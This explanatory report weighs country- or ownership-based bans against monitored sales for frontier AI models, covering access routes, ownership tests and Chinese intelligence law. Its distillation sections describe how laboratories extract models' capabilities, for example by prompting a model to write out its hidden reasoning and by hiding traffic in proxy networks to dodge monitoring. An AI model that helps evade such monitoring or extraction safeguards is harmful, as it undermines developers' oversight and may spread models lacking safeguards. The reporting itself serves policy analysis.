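# Access to frontier AI models: blocking buyers by country or selling to them under monitoring

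## How is a frontier model sold, and what can the seller control?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop several of them, named GPT, Gemini and Claude, and sell access over the internet to businesses and private users in many countries. All three have to decide how to treat buyers from rival states, above all China. A seller can impose a country-based restriction, which refuses buyers because of where they are, where their company is registered, who owns it or what nationality they hold. Or it can make a monitored sale, in which it identifies the buyer, watches how they use the model, and cuts them off if they break the terms. Much of the public evidence on both policies comes from the sellers, chiefly Anthropic, and they have a commercial stake in the choice between them.

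### Access without ownership

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the software that runs them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. The developer then cannot see users' prompts, withdraw the model, or stop users from retraining it to remove its safeguards.

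In most sales of frontier models, the customer gets access through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the seller's or a cloud provider's machines. The customer's software sends a request and receives text, while the weights stay on those machines. The seller can therefore inspect a request, decline to answer it, limit how many an account sends per minute, or close the account. It can also withhold part of the output. Sellers usually hide or summarise the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer.

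The seller cannot take back answers it has already delivered, so a customer who has stored a million of them still has them after the seller closes the account.

### Four routes to the same model

How much the developer knows about a user depends on how the user gets access. When a company buys directly, the developer holds its account and payment details, its network addresses and, unless the contract says otherwise, a record of the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names three Chinese laboratories as the source of covert campaigns and says the company identified them largely from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

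The account holder is often not the person using the model. For example, a firm that builds a legal research tool on Claude forwards its clients' questions to Anthropic, which may not learn who asked them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* partly address this by applying its usage policy and list of supported countries to both the customer and the customer's users, but the customer has to enforce these rules on users Anthropic never deals with.

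Chat subscribers deal directly with the developer, and Anthropic routinely keeps prompts and answers on its consumer plans. It knows less about who the subscribers are, since an e-mail address, a payment card and a network location do not establish who someone works for.

Cloud platforms are the most confusing route, because the big three each have a different arrangement for the same Claude models. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model, even on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* allows Anthropic to review content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft handles identity and billing and, according to Microsoft Learn, may share some customer contact and usage data with Anthropic. As of July 2026, Google Cloud required customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models, to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for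 abuse monitoring.

At the other extreme is Amazon Bedrock, the model platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model into accounts that only AWS operates, so the developer cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Fable 5 was briefly an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to share their traffic with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since reversed this. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores the Fable traffic and does any human review itself, and Anthropic receives none of the traffic. For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, Bedrock keeps no prompts, whatever setting the customer chooses. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that automated classifiers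 have flagged, for up to 30 days. The same prompt can therefore leave a record with the developer, a record with Amazon that the developer cannot open, or no record.

The record matters because some misuse does not show in any single request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a sophisticated user can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, and that a system that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* therefore makes 30-day storage of prompts and answers the default for the company's strongest models on every platform, with AWS holding the record on Bedrock. Anthropic lets eligible organisations opt out for a limited time, and they are meant to move to a scheme in which the monitoring data can stay in their own cloud storage and the warnings go to their own staff. That scheme suits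 a bank worried about stolen passwords, but it would work poorly when the buyer is the suspect, because the buyer's own staff would receive the warnings.

The last way to get access is through a reseller. Some resellers are ordinary businesses that work with the developer's consent. Others are proxy services, which pass their customers' requests to a model through accounts they control. These accounts are often fraudulent, meaning that someone opened them under a false identity or in breach of the seller's access rules. The developer sees the proxy's payment details and network addresses, along with a mix of requests from customers it can't identify. Anthropic says that one proxy network deliberately mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests to make detection harder. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants disclosure of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own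 a business, to cover the whole chain of resellers and enterprise customers.

### Four meanings of "country-based"

People use "blocking China" to mean at least four different tests, which exclude different buyers. A location test is based on where the user is, and a seller can apply it easily using network and billing addresses. An incorporation test is based on where the company is registered, which a seller can usually find in a public register. An ownership test is based on who the company's shareholders are. A nationality test applies to the individual, wherever that person lives and whoever employs them. The table applies each test, set to refuse mainland China and Hong Kong, to four invented buyers.

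| Buyer | Location | Incorporation | Ownership | Nationality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore company with staff in Singapore and a Beijing firm as sole shareholder | passes | passes | fails | depends on each employee |
| Shanghai branch office of a German manufacturer | fails | passes | passes | depends on each employee |
| Chinese citizen working for a Canadian start-up in Toronto | passes | passes | passes | fails |
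| Hong Kong company that two Americans own and run from California | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Most of the current argument is about the case in the first row. If only a buyer's location and place of incorporation are checked, a Chinese parent company can buy through a foreign subsidiary without lying.

Ownership tests need a threshold. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) covers companies controlled by owners from places such as China, including any company in which firms headquartered there hold more than 50%, directly or indirectly. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chose "at least 50 percent" for its Affiliates Rule and adds together the stakes of several restricted owners (BIS, 2025). Two restricted owners with 25% each would therefore bring a joint venture under the BIS rule.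 A fifty-fifty venture with a Chinese firm falls just short of Anthropic's threshold, though Anthropic's broader wording about control might still cover it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the BIS rule through January 10, 2027.

Nationality is the hardest of the four to apply to a business customer, because the account does not show its users' nationalities. The US government tried it in June 2026, when a directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Virtualization Review's *As Fable Mythos Flounder from Feds Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). This was far broader than a rule aimed only at China, since it covered the German manufacturer's German staff as well as the Chinese citizen in Toronto. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic suspended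 access to both models to comply and restored it on July 1, after the government lifted the restrictions.

A seller can also refuse buyers by name, and two US government lists are often mentioned in this context. One is the Section 1260H list, which names companies that the Pentagon has determined to be "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. It has included Alibaba and Baidu since June 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) says the main legal effect is on Pentagon purchasing. The Pentagon is banned from contracting with listed companies from June 30, 2026, and from making many purchases that include their goods or services a year later. A listing does not ban sales to these companies.

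BIS publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and individuals to whom certain exports need a licence. Each entry specifies which items need one. Under BIS regulations, a party can be listed on a reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

### Selling under watch

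A monitored sale starts with a know-your-customer check, in which the seller verifies the buyer's identity and ownership before or during the sale. Exporters already know this work. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) says that exporters would have to check who owns the buyer if the Affiliates Rule returned. An exporter that suspected a listed owner but couldn't determine its share might also have to apply for a licence before going ahead.

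After checking a buyer's identity, the seller needs to monitor how the buyer uses the model and be able to act on what it finds. If AWS's systems detect a likely violation, for example, AWS may ask the customer about its use of the service, and it may suspend a customer who has broken the terms or does not reply. Suspension does little to stop a buyer who can open another account under a new name, so the identity check and the monitoring depend on each other.

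A seller can also combine the two policies. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections, according to the Atlantic Council. Even a seller with the strictest country rule needs monitoring, because a buyer it has refused may come back through a proxy. The choice between blocking and monitored sales concerns only buyers who would identify themselves truthfully and whom a country rule would turn away.

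### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who wants a better coding model first writes, or uses software to write, many thousands of coding tasks that vary in detail but exercise the same skill. Each prompt can look harmless. One of Anthropic's examples is a request for the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any consultancy might send.

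Next the developer collects the teacher's outputs, the simplest of which are answers. A reasoning trace is more useful because it also shows the student how to reach the answer. Hiding the trace does not entirely protect it. Anthropic reports prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. The developer can also have the teacher write practice tasks for the student or grade the student's attempts against a rubric. Sellers count all this traffic in exchanges, each of which is a request and its response.

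Then the student trains. With collected answers, the procedure is ordinary imitation. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With grades, the developer uses reinforcement learning instead: the student produces several attempts, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The student may never see a sentence of the teacher's own prose in this version.

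Developers routinely distill their own large models, which are expensive to run, into smaller ones that keep much of the ability and cost less to run. The developer owns the original "teacher" model, can use its full reasoning traces, and decides what safeguards the smaller "student" model gets. Sellers call the same procedure "illicit distillation" when someone does it without the permission of the teacher's developer. The term covers breaches of contract that may not be crimes.

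How much a student model gains from distillation is disputed. Anthropic, an injured party, says that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions on the laboratories involved, but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a given campaign. It says the gain probably varies with the skill and with how well the laboratory uses the data.

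### Three harms, one refusal

Sellers and officials give three reasons for keeping a buyer out: military or intelligence use, such as help with cyber operations or surveillance; distillation; and help to a commercial rival. Anthropic gave the third reason in 2025, when it wrote that companies under Chinese control could use its models to compete globally with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. This reason is an ordinary business interest as well as a policy argument, so it deserves separate scrutiny.

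A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a seller refuses the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer. The retailer's programmers lose a good tool, which hampers a commercial rival at least until they find a substitute, but the refusal doesn't stop a laboratory that was already distilling the model through a proxy service. If the seller instead accepts the subsidiary and monitors it closely, the seller may well catch an attempt at distillation, which takes thousands of similar requests, but the retailer gets the full commercial benefit of the model.

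Military use fits neither pattern well. An intelligence analyst might need only a few dozen answers, so the account would look ordinary unless the content revealed its purpose. Armed forces can also do without an American seller. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Refusing the Chinese military an account does not affect those systems, but stopping distillation might, to the extent that DeepSeek's models get their abilities from American ones.

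## Which buyers do OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refuse?

OpenAI and Google refuse buyers mainly because of their location, and both sell to Chinese-owned firms in Singapore. Anthropic also has a location rule, and it refuses companies that are registered or headquartered in China or under Chinese control, wherever their staff work. None of the three companies' published country rules excludes a person just for being a Chinese citizen.

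### OpenAI

OpenAI sells only in the places on a public list. In June 2026, its *Supported countries and territories* included Singapore, Taiwan and the United Kingdom but left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of places it refuses. Customers who use the service from an unlisted place, or offer access to it there, may lose their account. A Californian company that builds an app on GPT therefore breaks the rule if it signs up users in Shanghai.

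China was already missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries when the company began to enforce it more strictly. In June 2024 OpenAI e-mailed developers in China and other unsupported places to warn that it would block their API traffic, and it began doing so on July 9, 2024.

OpenAI checks customers' payment methods as well as their network location. It blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. OpenAI also tells users that an account opened in a supported country may not work during a trip to an unsupported one, and that the error can continue after they get home until they clear their browser's cookies.

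The list doesn't cover ownership. The closest thing to a public rule on ownership is a statement OpenAI gave the Financial Times in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, OpenAI doesn't think "nationality alone should decide access", and it accepts some Chinese-owned customers outside mainland China if it can monitor them and enforce its rules there. This leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, since a Chinese-owned buyer can't tell from the statement whether OpenAI will accept it.

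### Google

Google has a similar list for the Gemini API. In June 2026 it also included Singapore, Taiwan and the United Kingdom and left out mainland China and Hong Kong. The lists differ on some other countries. Google's includes Venezuela but not Afghanistan, and OpenAI's does the reverse, so the companies can't both be copying the same government list.

A country's absence from Google's list is weaker evidence that its buyers are blocked than absence from OpenAI's. On the page with the list, Google advises developers in unlisted places to try the Gemini API in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building with AI models. A copy of the page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published later in June has the same advice but names a product from the Gemini Enterprise range instead of Vertex AI. Hong Kong isn't on the list, yet Google told the Financial Times that its AI tools are available there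 and in Singapore, under usage policies that forbid distillation. The most likely explanation is that customers in Hong Kong buy through Google Cloud. A buyer in mainland China might still be refused, because Google Cloud sells under its own terms.

Google's Colab service runs users' code on Google's machines. When that code calls Gemini, Google checks the machine's region rather than the user's.

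Google, like OpenAI, has no ownership threshold in its country list. Neither company appears to have changed its rule since July 2026.

### Anthropic

Anthropic also began with a list of countries. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* reported that an early list for the chat service Claude.ai covered 95 countries, including Singapore and the United Kingdom. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google Cloud limited customers and their users to the countries it supported, so those in other countries were not allowed to get access through Google Cloud instead.

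Anthropic introduced the ownership test, with its 50% threshold, on September 4, 2025, because companies from restricted regions had kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that the ban also covered organisations that used Claude through cloud services.

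Anthropic's current rules are in its Supported Regions Policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Claude is unavailable to people in unsupported regions and to certain entities incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled there. The policy treats Russia the same way as China, so the Russian business press covered it in more detail. Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that the controlling owners can be individuals as well as companies, and that the policy covers the API, Anthropic's own applications, and Claude models sold through cloud platforms and authorised resellers.

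It is debatable how much of this is new. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports tighter rules in its headline and links the change to Anthropic's plan to go public and its wish to remove customers who break the regional policy. *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, from the Russian technology site The Geek, reports that Anthropic called the new text a clarification in an October 8 post. Anthropic's description is fair for a typical subsidiary of a Chinese company, which the 2025 rule already excluded.

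The change matters more when the owner is an individual, such as a businessman in Shenzhen who owns all of a Singapore start-up. The 50% example in the 2025 announcement mentioned only holdings by companies, so Anthropic would have had to use its vaguer language about control. The new policy covers him explicitly. That wording may have been in force for some months before November. Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين* says the same provisions appeared in a version of May 12, 2026, but this is weak evidence because the Lebanese broadcaster took its report from Russian state media.

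### Buying the same models from a cloud provider

Anthropic's written rule is the same on every platform, but when a cloud company holds the customer's account, Anthropic depends on that company to apply it. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* relays claims that Chinese companies, including the payments group Ant Financial, got access through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of the cloud providers. The rule already applied to the buyers who were getting around it, and Anthropic responded in July 2026 by stepping up enforcement.

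When OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, which ran them in data centres outside the country. Microsoft may have changed its terms since then. To find out whether it can use the models, a buyer in China would need to read Microsoft's contract as well as OpenAI's list of supported countries.

A cloud provider can also end up applying different rules to two models it sells. Google Cloud, for example, offers both Gemini and Claude. Google's policy allows it to sell Gemini to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, but Anthropic's policy forbids selling Claude to the same company.

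### Four buyers

The table applies each company's rule to four buyers who tell the truth about who and where they are.

| Buyer | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore company that a Chinese parent wholly owns | may accept; OpenAI decides which Chinese-owned firms it serves | accepts | refuses |
| Singapore company in which a Chinese parent holds 49% | may accept; no published ownership threshold | accepts | not settled; depends on the other owners and on who has control |
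| Shanghai office of a US firm | refuses | refuses on the Gemini API; the list does not settle Google Cloud | refuses |
| Chinese citizen who works for a London bank | accepts | accepts | accepts, unless the bank is under Chinese control |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disagree most clearly about wholly owned Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply those of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, while Anthropic's rule excludes all of them.

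If the Chinese parent's stake falls to 49%, whether the buyer qualifies under Anthropic's rule depends on who holds the other 51%. If a Singapore family holds it and runs the company, the buyer should qualify. If the family holds 49% and a second Chinese company holds 2%, Chinese companies together own 51%. Anthropic's 2025 announcement uses the plural "companies" when it refers to ownership, which suggests that Anthropic would add the two stakes and refuse the buyer, but the announcement doesn't say so outright.

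American ownership doesn't help the Shanghai office, because all three companies restrict use by location. The firm's engineers in Chicago can use Claude, but their colleagues in Shanghai can't. According to Al-Manar's account of the November policy, the location rule applies even to employees of organisations that Anthropic accepts elsewhere. A Shanghai engineer who flies to Chicago can use Claude there if the office is only a branch of the US company. But many foreign firms operate in China through a subsidiary registered there. Anthropic refuses companies registered in unsupported countries even when their staff work elsewhere, so an engineer employed by the subsidiary would still be excluded in Chicago.

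The London case is easier. The Geek explains that Russian citizenship doesn't exclude someone who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company, and the same reasoning should apply to Chinese citizenship. If her employer were instead the London subsidiary of a Chinese state bank, Anthropic's rule would exclude both her and her British colleagues.

The US government's June 2026 directive against foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

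### What an ownership test requires

A location test can run automatically on every request, but an ownership test takes much more work because someone has to find out who owns the buyer. According to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers when it introduced its ownership test in 2025. Anthropic announced the rule without explaining how it would check them.

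To find out who owns a buyer, the seller usually starts with a company register, which in many countries lists a company's direct shareholders. If a shareholder is another company, the seller has to look that company up too, perhaps in another country, and keep going until it reaches people, a government, or a company it can classify by its headquarters. Some offshore registers don't publish shareholders. The seller then has to ask the buyer for documents, and a buyer that wants to hide its owner can leave some out.

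The seller also needs to know where to stop tracing ownership. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, and investors around the world own its shares. A seller that checked only where the parent was registered would miss the connection to China, and one that traced the shares to their final owners might conclude that Alibaba wasn't Chinese-owned. Anthropic avoids both problems by using the location of a company's headquarters. Alibaba runs its business from Hangzhou, so it counts as a company from an unsupported region, and so does any subsidiary it majority-owns.

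It is harder to tell which region an owner is from when the owner is an individual, who has no headquarters. The reports of the November policy refer to individuals "from" unsupported regions, which could mean residents or citizens of those regions. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for ten years and owns a company there would pass a residence test but fail a citizenship test.

Indirect holdings raise a question of arithmetic. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the buyer. One method multiplies the stakes along the chain:

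0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the buyer. One method multiplies the two percentages, so the Chinese company's share of the buyer is 36% and the buyer passes. The other method traces who controls each company in turn. The Chinese company owns a majority of the holding company, so the holding company's entire 60% stake counts as Chinese and the buyer fails.

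Following control is not always the stricter method. Suppose the Chinese company owns 40% of the buyer directly and 40% of a holding company that owns the remaining 60%. Multiplication gives

0.40 + (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.64,

so the buyer fails. A seller that followed control would count only the direct 40%, because the Chinese company has no majority in the holding company, and the buyer would pass. Anthropic's phrase "directly or indirectly" doesn't say which method it uses. Its separate wording about control suggests that it could refuse the buyer in the first example whatever the multiplication shows.

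A seller can't settle every case by counting shares, because an owner can control a company without a majority. A Chinese parent with 49% may win every shareholder vote if thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them take part. It may own a class of shares with extra votes, or have a contractual right to appoint most of the directors. It may be the company's only lender or largest customer, which gives it influence but not control in the ordinary legal sense. Registers rarely show these arrangements. The seller would have to read the company's constitution and its shareholder agreements, which are often private, and make a judgement that another seller might not share.

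A fixed 50% ownership threshold avoids that work and lets buyers know in advance whether they qualify, but it also lets them see how to restructure to get below it. A Chinese parent that owns 51% of a subsidiary can sell a 2% stake and keep running it as before. A control test addresses this but leaves honest joint ventures unsure whether they can buy. Anthropic uses both tests, so a company below the threshold can't be certain that it qualifies.

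Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* put much of the burden of uncertainty about ownership on the customer. Customers must answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the regional policy, without first proving who owns the company, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before ending the contract for a material breach. The customer can fix the breach during that time, though a joint venture could have to find a new shareholder to do so.

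## Why block buyers by country or ownership?

The case for refusing Chinese-owned buyers rests mainly on what the Chinese state could make them do. A supporter doesn't have to believe that any particular buyer means harm. The argument has four steps:

1. The Chinese state can compel a company under Chinese control to hand over data or help its intelligence services.
2. A subsidiary abroad remains under that control.
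3. The seller can't see what a buyer does with the model's answers, and can't take them back.
4. Refusing the buyer therefore prevents harm that monitoring could only record.

Anthropic gave the first two steps when it announced its ownership test in 2025. It didn't spell out the other two, but an ownership test needs them to do better than monitoring. Anthropic separately argues that Chinese laboratories can use American models to get around US controls on chip exports.

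Other supporters mostly defend parts of this case. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) interprets Chinese law much as Anthropic does. The essay in Just Security calls for sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the companies they own, but not on every Chinese-owned company.

### The power to compel

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand this help. Tanner (2017) notes in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law does not expressly allow anyone to refuse.

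Two other laws are more specific. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security authorities obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The authorities must first go through a strict approval procedure. An organisation that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000). Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the same authorities technical support, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

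Suppose a Singapore subsidiary sends copies of Claude's answers to its parent in Shenzhen. The police could demand the stored text from the parent under the Data Security Law. An intelligence agency that wanted the company to ask Claude new questions on its behalf would have to rely on the vaguer duty in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law.

Specialists disagree about how far that duty goes. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text mentions only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law, though he doubts that companies gained much from the change. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, reads the change as a way to cover every type of organisation. Jeremy Daum, the editor of the website China Law Translate, argues that it is far from clear that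 Article 7 was ever meant to require active help with gathering information, and that the law penalises only obstruction. But he accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

The exact wording may not matter much. Carlsson says companies struggle to refuse because of the state's basic power over them, which doesn't come from any one law. Donald Clarke, a professor of Chinese law at George Washington University, gives the example of Jack Ma in U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*. Ma, the head of Alibaba, disappeared for several months after he criticised Chinese financial regulation, although he could afford any lawyer.

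If the state's power comes from its hold over people and assets in China, however, Chinese-owned companies aren't the only ones exposed to it. Clarke says that any company operating in China is exposed to government pressure, which would include an American carmaker with a factory there. NCSC's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) warns that China may force the Chinese employees of US companies to assist its intelligence services, though it adds that its summary is not legal analysis. Anthropic sells to US companies with Chinese operations as long as they use Claude outside China. To justify treating Chinese-owned companies differently, it has to show that ownership gives the state additional power over them.

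Another objection is that a state's power to compel companies is not evidence that it has used that power. Western governments had this argument about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A US National Security Agency official said no "smoking gun" evidence was coming, according to CyberScoop's *No ‘smoking gun’ evidence coming on Huawei, NSA official says*. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argued that none of the Chinese cyber espionage against the United States in the previous ten years had relied on the target using Huawei products. Anthropic's 2025 announcement doesn't give an example of the Chinese state compelling a subsidiary to misuse Claude.

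Supporters can fairly reply that Article 7 also requires people to keep intelligence secrets, so few cases would become public, but this secrecy also makes their claim almost impossible to disprove. The evidence that some companies help willingly is better. A Just Security essay reports that US officials have said DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. It also cites a CSET analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related military contracts, which found that Chinese policy creates regular routes from commercial laboratories into military systems. This evidence is a good reason to refuse companies that supply the army, but a much weaker reason to refuse a Chinese-owned retailer.

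The argument that Beijing can compel companies to help it supports only one of the three aims, preventing military and intelligence use. Laboratories that distill Claude and companies that use it to compete with American firms do so for their own benefit and don't need to be ordered to.

### Subsidiaries abroad

The Chinese government denies that Chinese companies have to spy for it abroad. The Financial Times quoted Zhang Yesui, then a vice-minister of foreign affairs, as saying that China asks companies "to strictly abide by local laws" overseas. Huawei paid the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun for an opinion, which concluded that the National Intelligence Law had no territorial jurisdiction over Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and their staff. Huawei also paid Clifford Chance, a London firm, to review the opinion. Clifford Chance generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*.

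The text of the other two laws partly supports the Chinese government's position. The Cybersecurity Law covers networks within mainland China, which CSET's translator notes excludes Hong Kong. The Data Security Law mostly covers data handling on the mainland, but it also allows for liability when activity elsewhere harms China's national security or public interest.

Carlsson thinks the National Intelligence Law reaches further. A company's nationality usually depends on where its parent has its seat or does most of its business. On that principle, the law can cover a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries but would not cover the foreign parent of a company operating in China. Anthropic needs to show that Chinese ownership gives the state this extra control. The Chinese state can pressure General Motors' staff in Shanghai, but those staff can't give orders to head office in Detroit. A Chinese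 parent, however, can instruct its subsidiary in Singapore and, as Carlsson notes, replace the managers with Chinese citizens, who have their own duty to cooperate.

Even if Huawei's lawyers are right about jurisdiction, that should give a seller little comfort, because a parent company can ask its subsidiary for a copy of its files without an intelligence law. The subsidiary's managers might break Singapore law by complying with an intelligence request. That gives the seller some protection, but it would have to trust the managers to put the law ahead of their employer.

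The premise is strongest for a wholly owned subsidiary and weaker for a joint venture in which a Chinese company holds 51% but an independent partner appoints the managers and controls the computer systems. It could also apply where there is no Chinese owner, since Carlsson says that people outside China can face pressure through relatives or property there. To remove all of that risk, a seller would have to refuse many people because of their nationality or family, and none of the three companies' published rules call for that. Blocking by ownership is a compromise, because ownership is a formal kind of control that a seller has some chance of checking.

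### What the seller can't take back

Suppose a Chinese-owned security company in Singapore asks for software that detects unusual traffic on a large network. The seller can read the request and the code, but it can't see whether the company installs the software at a bank or passes it to an agency that monitors dissidents. If the seller learns a month later that the agency has the software, it can close the account, but the software will keep working.

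Distillation can make the loss more widespread, because anyone with the weights of a student model trained on Claude's answers can use and copy what it learned. Anthropic warned in 2026 that such a model's capabilities can spread beyond any single government's control if a laboratory publishes it. Anthropic also expects distilled models to lack the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Just Security says more cautiously that research suggests distillation can weaken a model's safeguards.

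The claim that "monitoring could only record the harm" is too strong as a general claim, because distillation requires a large number of answers and a seller that notices early can withhold most of them. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the campaign ran to more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say how many came before it noticed, so the case doesn't show that a seller can detect distillation early enough to withhold most of the answers.

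The case for refusing to sell is stronger for military and intelligence use, where a few answers may be enough to cause harm before monitoring detects it. This concern matters least for commercial rivalry, because the seller can see a rival's ordinary use of the model from the start.

### The link to chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to an essay in Just Security, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that China's lack of advanced semiconductors is "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". The essay also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

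Selling access to a model could weaken these controls in two ways. First, Claude runs on chips in an American company's data centre, so a Chinese-owned company that uses it gets some of the benefit of hardware that its parent can't import. That benefit ends when the account closes. Second, the buyer can use distillation to make a model that it keeps, and that model reproduces some of what the American chips helped to create. This is why Anthropic says that distillation undermines the chip controls.

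Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, chip controls already limit how much a laboratory can do with the answers it collects, and refusing access matters less than it would if distillation could fully replace chips.

Anthropic also uses the argument in a way that is hard to test. It says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories doesn't show that chip controls have failed, because the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. That may be true, but slow progress would also count as a success for the controls. Testing the claim therefore requires knowing how much these laboratories gain from distillation, which outsiders can hardly measure. Smuggling makes the claim even harder to judge. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had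 trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

US policy on chips has also become less strict. In January 2026 the Trump administration replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export two advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese commercial buyers. A seller that refuses every Chinese-owned company is now stricter than the government is about these chips. The government still restricts the faster Blackwell chips and can reject suspicious buyers. Defenders of a blanket refusal can cite this, but it supports examining each buyer, which is closer to a monitored sale than to an ownership test.

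The link to chip controls is mainly a reason to prevent distillation. It justifies refusing an ordinary business only if the controls are meant to hold back the whole Chinese economy.

### Commercial rivals

The arguments about compulsion and irreversibility don't support Anthropic's aim of denying help to commercial rivals. Justifying that aim requires the separate premise that the seller or its government should want Chinese companies to be less competitive even when they obey the law.

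Just Security applies this premise to AI developers. American laboratories spend billions of dollars on computing power for training and hope to recover the money from subscriptions and API fees. A Chinese laboratory that distills their models and publishes the result threatens that revenue, which also pays for the next model. This is a serious argument against selling to distillers, but not against selling to a retailer that pays full price, since its fees help fund the training.

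An Anthropic executive described a narrower aim for the policy to the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive said the company's leadership wanted to limit Beijing's ability to use its technology for military and intelligence purposes. That aim fits the legal argument much better.

### Harmless buyers

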